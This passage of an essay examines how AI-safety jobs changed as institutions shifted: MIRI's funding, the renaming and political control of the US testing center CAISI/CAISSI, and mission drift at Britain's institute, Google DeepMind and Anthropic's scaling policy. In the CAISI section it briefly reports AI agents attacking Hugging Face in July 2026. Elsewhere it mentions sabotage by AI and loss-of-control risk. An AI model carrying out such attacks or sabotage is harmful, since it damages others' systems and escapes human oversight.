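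MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). That gave it 15 months of runway, short of its two-year target, so it tried to raise another $6 million in its first fundraiser since 2019. It raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, which means many of MIRI's old supporters accepted the new strategy.

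Two larger gifts followed in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, as MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported. Added to the expected reserves, all this money would cover more than three years at the planned rate:

$$\frac{\$10\text{M} + \$3.4\text{M} + \$2.9\text{M} + \$10\text{M}}{\$8\text{M per year}} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

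MIRI's actual runway depends on how fast it hires, since it had said its 2026 costs could exceed $10 million. Moskovitz provided about 61% of the new money, nearly three times as much as the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors and the matching grant combined. He is also Coefficient Giving's main backer, so MIRI is less independent of the field's largest funder than its long list of small donors suggests. But MIRI already has the money, so its current runway won't shrink if he loses interest.

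### Warning, control and what staff could take with them

| | FHI | MIRI's Agent Foundations team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First clear sign of trouble | Hiring freeze in 2020 | Decision process in early 2024 |
| Time from that sign to the end | More than three years | About six months |
| Who decided | The Faculty and the university | MIRI's senior leaders |
| What staff could take | Ideas, contacts and, for one team, a new organization | Ideas and contacts |

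FHI's staff had far more warning than MIRI's, but it was harder to interpret. The freeze could have ended, and it did loosen from time to time, so staying and hoping was not foolish. MIRI's researchers knew that their leaders were considering the team's future and could argue for it with them directly. FHI's researchers had to persuade people outside the institute, and for much of 2023 their director could not speak for them.

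Researchers from both FHI and MIRI could take their ideas and reputations with them. The Centre for the Governance of AI also kept its team together, because it left FHI as a group and set up its own organization before FHI closed. The former MIRI researchers had no agreed leader or shared research plan, according to the supporter who was trying to help them. One commenter thought they shouldn't force themselves to agree on a plan, since people doing exploratory research may do better work when each follows their own ideas. That independence made it harder to find one employer for all of them.

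If MIRI had kept the team under its legal umbrella, the researchers could have raised money as a group without setting up a charity. But MIRI would have been their host institution, with the same kind of power over them that the Faculty of Philosophy had over FHI.

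## How the US government's AI testing institute was changed

The US government has kept its AI testing institute open since 2023, but has renamed it twice and narrowed its official purpose. In 2026 two directors left within three months, and White House officials restricted what the staff could publish. The unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. No law establishes the unit, so the president and the commerce secretary can change it almost at will.

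| When | What happened | What staff kept | What they lost or risked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | NIST prepared to dismiss its newest staff | The institute and its testing work | Their director and, for most, any security in their own job |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Parent agency, work with AI companies | Safety as the official purpose |
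| April 2026 | A new director was out within days | Their duties | A leader who had worked at frontier labs |
| June 2026 | White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Internal testing | Much of their public readership |
| July 2026 | The next director resigned | Their duties | A full-time director |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and senior staff began answering to the White House | The written remit | Distance from the White House |

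### The planned cut of February 2025

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions. Its staff wrote guidance on AI safety and tested new models with the consent of the companies that built them. In late 2024 they and their British counterparts published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had already left, so neither body had a permanent head when Axios reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and many of the staff who ran its semiconductor program.

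The targets were probationary employees, federal staff who had recently been hired or promoted. Probation usually lasts a year. After that, a permanent employee accused of poor work or misconduct normally gets 30 days' notice, a chance to reply and the right to appeal to an independent board. In February 2025 an agency could dismiss a probationary employee with a short written notice that her performance or conduct was inadequate. She could appeal to the board only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination based on party politics or marital status.

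Laying off permanent staff to save money takes longer than dismissing new hires, because the agency has to rank permanent staff by seniority and other factors and usually give them 60 days' notice. An administration that wants to cut staff quickly therefore has a reason to start with the newest employees, whatever they work on.

This makes a new agency unusually vulnerable to cuts in probationary staff. Suppose an old laboratory has 100 staff and replaces eight a year, while a new institute has hired 30 of its 40 staff in the past 12 months. If everyone on probation were dismissed, the laboratory would lose 8% of its staff and the institute 75%. The 497 people covered by the cut at NIST were about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees, but most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting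 of standards agency*. The cut could have ended the institute even if nobody who ordered it had an opinion about AI.

Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted", and Meyer wrote that it was "effectively done for". Both were describing dismissals that NIST had not yet made, and it is unclear how many of the institute's staff later lost their jobs. The institute survived. Its staff published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, and it was recruiting by December. Even so, a probationary employee would have had good reason to take another job that February.

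Probationary employees elsewhere in the government went to court. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered the Commerce Department and other agencies to reinstate those they had dismissed, but an appeals court suspended the order in April. That month Trump also changed the rules for anyone hired later, so that probationary employees lose their jobs at the end of the period unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. Previously, they became permanent unless the agency acted.

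### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The British government had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute that February.

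Burkhardt (2025) wrote in *NIST Announcements*, slides he presented as NIST's acting director, that the center would stay within NIST and become the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. Much of the center's practical work could continue, but its list of concerns changed.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Safe and trustworthy AI | "Harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
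| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and known harms | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Standards for identifying it | Not listed |
| Other countries | Cooperation with their safety institutes | Testing rivals' models, and opposing foreign rules that burden US companies |

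A biologist who tested whether models could help someone make a pathogen could do nearly the same job under either remit. A researcher interested in whether future systems might escape human control had more reason to worry, because a manager could argue that nobody had yet demonstrated the risk. That argument became harder to make after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Some outsiders who had opposed the February cut welcomed the new remit. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the planned dismissals a gift to China. He praised CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

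CAISI also gained work through the administration's AI Action Plan, which assigned it seventeen tasks, from national security evaluations to voluntary standards. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, listed openings for engineers, biologists and cybersecurity experts in Washington and San Francisco, and described the center as "a startup within government".

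Senior officials disagreed about which of these tasks mattered most. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a House panel in January 2026 that CAISI should focus on standards because that was what NIST was good at. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the panel, instead emphasized model evaluations, which he called essential for the agencies that regulate particular industries. Under Kratsios's approach, an evaluator could keep her job at CAISI but find that her specialty was no longer part of its work.

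NIST set up an AI Safety Consortium in 2024 to get advice from companies, universities and nonprofits, and it grew to about 280 members. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from this group's name, renaming it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Two of its six new working groups still deal with safety, one covering risks and impacts and the other chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

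### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days he no longer had the job, and officials gave reporters different explanations.

According to the department, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when it decided to "move in a different direction" and selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported this account, but at first said Burns would leave CAISI.

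Other outlets reported that Burns had started work and that the White House, not the Commerce Department, had forced him out. The Washington Post reported that the White House did so once it realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Hill reported that he was in the job for four days and also attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The Wall Street Journal reported only that some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was behind it.

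Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. That feud had nothing to do with CAISI, but it explains the haste of Burns's removal better than the department's vague phrase does. However, the reporters relied on unnamed sources. Their accounts also suggest that Commerce and the White House had not agreed on his appointment beforehand, even though his CV would have shown that Anthropic was his most recent employer.

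People moving from a frontier lab into government can do little about this risk. The department presumably wanted Burns for his experience with advanced models, but he seems to have lost the job because he gained that experience at a company that had quarreled with the administration. Nothing in these reports suggests that CAISI's other former lab employees lost their jobs for the same reason. A director is more visible than an engineer, and the White House has more reason to care who holds the position.

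Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, July 2026). In April, though, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without indicating in the quoted statement that he would serve only temporarily.

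NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of CAISI, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) also reported. He had led NIST for only three weeks. The department expected to announce Fall's permanent replacement in the coming weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

The staff's allies in the White House were changing too. David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had become more important, largely because new models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out serious cyberattacks.

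### The halt to published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of what advanced models can do in a cyberattack. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI, which was already testing models for these capabilities, was not one of the three.

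A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's staff continued testing models and working with other agencies. In May the White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

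Some of the Journal's sources saw the halt as a contest over who controls model testing. They thought the June order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and they were annoyed with Cairncross. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role and asked for it to get more resources. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation, and that the whole administration was working closely together.

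The administration had a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help criminals do the same. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and still publish its methods and overall findings, which outside researchers could check. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow this "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that CAISI's public reports helped other researchers and warned American companies about insecure Chinese models.

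The halt was partial. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's report, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. CAISI's testers judged it probably the most capable model of its kind at release, and similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model from the previous December. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results for security.

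Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model, or they may have relaxed the instruction by July. An exception seems more likely, because a report that rates a Chinese model below American ones is unlikely to embarrass the administration or the US companies that let CAISI test their products. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on CAISI's page.

The staff also published other kinds of work. A NIST list of news from mid-November includes a joint exercise with the UK institute and advice, issued under the CAISSI name, on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The interruption mainly affected assessments of particular models, which are what most outsiders wanted from the center. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

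An evaluator whose reports stay inside the government could have a harder time finding her next job if the government dismisses her. Universities and nonprofits often judge candidates by their published work, and she may be unable to describe two years of classified or unreleased tests in an interview. Someone planning to move to a security agency or a defense company might not mind, because those employers are used to candidates who can't discuss their work.

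### Senior staff move closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters, in a summary published by CNA, said they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where officials made decisions about AI. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job.

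Neither new boss was an obvious supporter of the center's evaluators. Kratsios had said in January that the center should focus on standards. Cairncross had told it to stop publishing, and his rivals suspected that he wanted to control the testing himself.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials, who withheld their names for fear of repercussions for current staff, said the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is less drastic than a transfer, and it's unclear whether the three officials have physically moved or changed employers. Federal employees on temporary assignment normally keep their old posts, so the three may have formally lost nothing. They may still find it hard to satisfy a commerce secretary and two White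 House officials who want different things.

The Associated Press also reported a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the UK institute gets. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 evaluators and leaves nothing for computing power. A unit of that size would struggle to test every major model even with stable leadership.

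### Where the name CAISSI came from

Trump's "Super Intelligence" order almost certainly caused the second renaming. After a White House lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026, he directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the directive and notes that researchers already use the term to mean an AI far better than people at every mental task.

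The dates are consistent with this account. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still has its original publication date, but NIST last edited it on 30 September, the day after the lunch. By 12 October Reuters was calling the testing unit CAISSI. Other departments also adopted the term. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

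The order explains only part of the new name, since replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. Someone also rearranged the words, perhaps so that the new abbreviation would look and sound almost the same as the old one. NIST has not explained the choice on the unit's page.

This renaming changed far less than the one in 2025. Burkhardt's slides of June 2025 described CAISI as the industry's contact for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, had the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". According to the page, staff were still to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and look for hidden weaknesses in rivals' models. The reporting lines and the limits on publication affected employees' work much more than the name did,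 so an employee who judged by the name would wrongly think the second change was the bigger one.

### Political control or a stronger position

Critics of the move toward the White House fear that officials will change or play down findings to suit the president or the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these posts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

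Some evidence supports them. Besides removing Burns and stopping the assessments, White House staff have resisted releasing information about the testing system. In a letter sent around the end of October, Cairncross's office refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the system, despite a September agreement between the two that followed a lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. These actions show control over who runs the unit and what the public learns from it, which would make an altered result hard to detect, but they don't show that anyone has altered one.

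The critics can also overstate how much independence the unit has lost. CAISI has always been part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, although the Associated Press called it an independent division. Lutnick was able to rename it and rewrite its purpose in 2025 without moving anyone. Its staff did have some distance from daily politics, a parent agency known for neutral measurement, and the ability to publish.

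Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because in mid-2026 the unit was in danger of being ignored. The White House had left CAISI out of the AI section of a national security memo and had not named it as a participant in Gold Eagle, a new center for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. If the NSA and the Treasury were going to run the important tests, a CAISI less close to the White House might have kept its independence but had little to do.

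Cairncross's office has also influenced AI companies in a way that a small Commerce unit probably couldn't. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's testing institute until the US government had examined them, and Anthropic appears to have complied, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Staff in Cairncross's office might get better access to models but would have less say over what happened to their findings.

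So far there is stronger evidence of tighter control than of more influence. The limits on publication have been in place for months, but the extra money is still only hoped for. A larger budget and a permanent director would strengthen the case for the move. An unfavorable public report on an American company's model would be even stronger evidence against the critics.

An engineer who responded to the December 2025 recruitment page and started at CAISI in late January 2026 would by late November have seen two directors leave, the White House restrict her team's publications, and her employer change its name. She would probably have kept the same salary and much the same work. She would still be on probation, and her job would end in January 2027 unless the agency certified that it wanted to keep her.

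### What a law could protect

Congress has tried before to give the unit a legal basis. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have established a federal center for this kind of work, but neither became law.

In January 2026 Obernolte revived the idea of making CAISI permanent, announcing plans to do so through what he called the Great American AI Act. He argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency. Kratsios also supported making the center permanent. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This was about two weeks after the news that the center had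 to stop publishing.

A law that establishes the center would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it on his own, and could fix its name and main duties. It would protect individual employees less. Unless Congress added further limits, the administration could still replace the director, dismiss probationary employees, and keep assessments secret.

Even after Congress authorizes funding for an agency, it has to approve the money separately, usually every year. It can defund an agency it created by law, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

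Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, so Obernolte would need their support to get a new version through committee. They may want stronger guarantees of publication and independence than he proposed, and Trump would be less likely to sign a bill that included them.

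## When the job continues but its purpose changes

Mission drift occurs when the purpose of a job or organization changes but the employment continues. At the US testing institute, for example, evaluators kept their jobs but lost many of their readers. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, Google and Anthropic have also kept their jobs through changes that critics saw as drift.

### Telling drift from an ordinary change

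An employer can change its name without changing its work. The US AI Safety Institute's written remit hardly changed when it became CAISI. A new method doesn't change a job's purpose either. An evaluator who used to write tests by hand and now has an AI system write them is still looking for the same dangers.

A justified change of priorities is harder to recognize, because the subject of the work may change completely. Suppose a company moves a tester from biological weapons to cyberattacks. She is still helping to prevent catastrophes if the company moved her because its newest model can break into computer networks. But if it moved her because her reports were upsetting a large customer, her job now partly serves that customer. Her new work is the same either way, so she has to look at the reason for the change.

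An employee can judge the employer's reason for a change by asking whether it would persuade someone who cared only about the original purpose and had no stake in the employer's success. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defense of the safety policy he helped rewrite for Anthropic, argues that people should judge a change on its merits rather than presume it is bad. That is a sensible way to decide whether the employer was right, but an employee also needs to know whether this is still the job she accepted. It may not be, even if the employer was right.

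Comparing the answers to four questions before and after the change can help her decide:

1. What do staff study?
2. Who receives their findings?
3. Can they publish the findings?
4. Can they stop or alter a decision?

The fourth question covers more than a veto, because a tester who can't block a launch may still be able to delay it, get a fault fixed or take her objection to the board. Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, since people take jobs for different reasons.

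| | UK institute, 2025 | Google's responsibility team, 2026 | Anthropic's safety policy, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What staff study | Bias and free speech out, crime in | Reportedly the same | Mostly the same, with sabotage by AI added |
| Who receives the findings | More officials who work on crime | Probably new managers in global affairs | More employees, directors and outsiders |
| Publication | No new limit announced | Unclear | More than before |
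| Power over decisions | No legal power over launches, before or after | Staff expect less | Less on paper |

### Britain's move from safety to security

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained why in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

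The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with those subjects, for instance through a competition that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He also set up a team at the institute to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

Officials played down the difference. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). If Hogarth was right, the change made little difference to most of the staff, but anyone who studied bias saw their work change a great deal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent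 that he was "deeply concerned".

The new name could also have worried researchers who study loss of control, the danger that people will be unable to direct or stop an AI system. Security agencies usually deal with criminals and hostile states, not AI systems that cause harm on their own. Kyle addressed this concern, writing that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

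The government's later spending fits his letter. The institute launched its £15 million alignment fund five months after the renaming, and alignment research is one of the main ways of preventing loss of control. The Associated Press puts the British institute's 2026 budget at roughly $80 million. Work on loss of control therefore probably grew after the renaming, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The fund pays researchers outside the institute, and the overall budget doesn't show how the institute's own staff are divided between loss of control and crime. A count of staff by subject for 2024 and 2026 would be much better evidence.

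The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute. Because the institute depends on companies' cooperation, its evaluators' work could also lose much of its value even if no British minister changes the remit.

Judged by the four questions, the renaming was clearly drift for a researcher working on bias, but closer to just a change of name for someone testing whether models can help make weapons. A specialist in loss of control had reason to worry in February 2025 and less reason by the end of July.

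### Google moves a team from DeepMind to global affairs

In late August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. The reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move. According to Shopifreaks' newsletter summary of her report, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), the team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

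Staff had told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the teams building Google's Gemini models were doing. Some had asked to join research groups instead. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that people inside the company feared the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports concern about the team's access.

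In 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its announcement *Building for our AI future*. By that reasoning, moving responsibility staff out of DeepMind has a disadvantage. But the same announcement said Google had moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Google has used both arrangements for years, so putting testers outside DeepMind doesn't by itself show that it has stopped caring about their results.

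The transfer was part of a wider reorganization and followed a change in DeepMind's leadership. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (August 2026) announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, would lead DeepMind. He or other executives may have wanted DeepMind to focus on building models, without having any complaint about the responsibility team.

Google (2026), a company report on responsible AI, describes expert reviews that Google's products go through before launch. If the transferred staff still take part in those reviews, and see each model as early as they used to, they are still doing most of their old job. But they would report to people whose job is to persuade governments and the public, and who might not welcome a report that Gemini could help someone make a weapon. Those managers also have a reason to want accurate reports, since a company that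 misleads a regulator can get into serious trouble.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research a month earlier had raised the opposite worry, that safety staff would be too close to the model builders to resist them. Both worries are reasonable, because a tester needs early access to the model and a manager who doesn't mind bad news, and a reorganization can easily improve one while damaging the other.

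Google's staff made their predictions before the move took effect in early September, so the reports show that drift was a danger but not that it happened. The first few Gemini launches after the transfer would be a fair test. The staff were right if the team got the models later than before or stopped attending the meetings where managers decide whether to launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

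Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic committed to pausing the development or release of its models if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

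Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026). First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that no one could yet protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

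Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one careful company paused while the others kept going, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

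The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself publicly. It will still delay a very capable model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In April, according to its update log, the company added a sentence confirming that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That sentence doesn't commit the company to pausing, so an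 employee can't hold the company to it as she could to a promise.

### How firm the old promise was

The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely, so the change troubled them less than it troubled others.

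Many people outside the company had understood something much stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had said he should hold Anthropic accountable to it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who defended the policy in public, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger answered that he had been describing what the text required, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it.

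Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. Both accounts can be correct, because a private conversation in a job interview leaves no record, and the senior staff who wrote the policy may have understood it differently from the colleagues who repeated it.

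Most critics did not insist that Anthropic keep its word regardless of the consequences. Habryka thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it and deserved blame for breaking a promise. thezvi took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before the day it would have had to pause, but thought the company had still made future promises by AI companies harder to believe. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, accepted part of the criticism, saying the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

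Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the new reports. They still complained that Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to leave out of the public reports, and has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, which would also have given those employees some security.

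For a safety engineer at Anthropic, the answers to the second and third questions improved. Colleagues with ordinary clearance can now read the full risk reports, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive them, and the public gets a redacted version. In April the trust, whose members choose some of Anthropic's directors, gained the power to request an outside review. Anthropic later agreed to let METR's evaluators speak to its staff.

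The engineer's position is weaker on the fourth question, because she can no longer cite a rule and has to persuade people instead. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard was itself a reason to stop, and an executive who wanted to continue had to explain why. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. They need approval from the board and the trust only if their argument for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

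How much an Anthropic employee lost depends on why she joined. If she wanted to build better safeguards, her job hardly changed. But if she agreed to work at a frontier lab because it had promised to stop if necessary, she lost the main condition on which she had accepted the job, however good Anthropic's reasons were.

### Why staff may notice late

The February rewrite was large and public, but Anthropic had been revising the policy in smaller steps since 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's version 3.0 lists some of them:

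- In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it reached the level below.
- In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of malicious employee from the threats its security had to withstand, in the same month that it first activated those protections.

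Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each revision, and some added new thresholds or reports. Few people would resign over any one of them. An employee who compares each version only with the previous one will find little to object to, and may never compare the latest with the one she read before taking the job. If each of five revisions keeps 90% of what she valued, only 59% (0.9^5) remains.

People can also accept a new reassurance in place of an old one without noticing that the old one failed. Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, said Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, the scaling policy became the reason for trusting it. Anthropic has disputed ever making the first promise, and Habryka says much of the evidence that it did is private.

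The people most likely to object to a new purpose are also the most likely to leave early. Suppose five members of a team of 20 think its purpose has changed. Three of them resign, and managers replace them with people who like the new purpose. The share of objectors falls from 25% to 10%, so meetings become calmer and a staff survey shows more confidence in the leadership, though the work has not improved. The two remaining objectors may conclude that they were worrying too much.

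Drift is also easy to miss because the salary and title stay the same, and high pay makes it more tempting not to look closely. Habryka argued that senior Anthropic staff had become extremely rich, and that the policy had also benefited them by making critics more willing to accept their working there. This doesn't show that any of them judged the rewrite dishonestly, but an employee in that position has reason to check her conclusions with someone who doesn't own shares.

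### Staying or leaving

An employee who stays can argue with the people who make the decisions, and knows things that outsiders don't. At Anthropic, she can read the unredacted risk reports, report a suspected breach of the company's safety policy anonymously, and send that report to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally about a possible breach. These channels are useful when managers break the rules, but they don't help much when managers weaken the rules, because following a weakened rule isn't a breach.

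*Why I left Google DeepMind* is a first-person account of trying to change a company from inside. Its author learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security and campaigned for it to stop. The campaign grew into an attempt to keep Google from signing a military AI deal that the author thought unethical. An outsider would have found it harder to organize Google employees. The account is only a rough guide to how such efforts go, because the author eventually left and the dispute was more about Google's customers than the content of a safety job.

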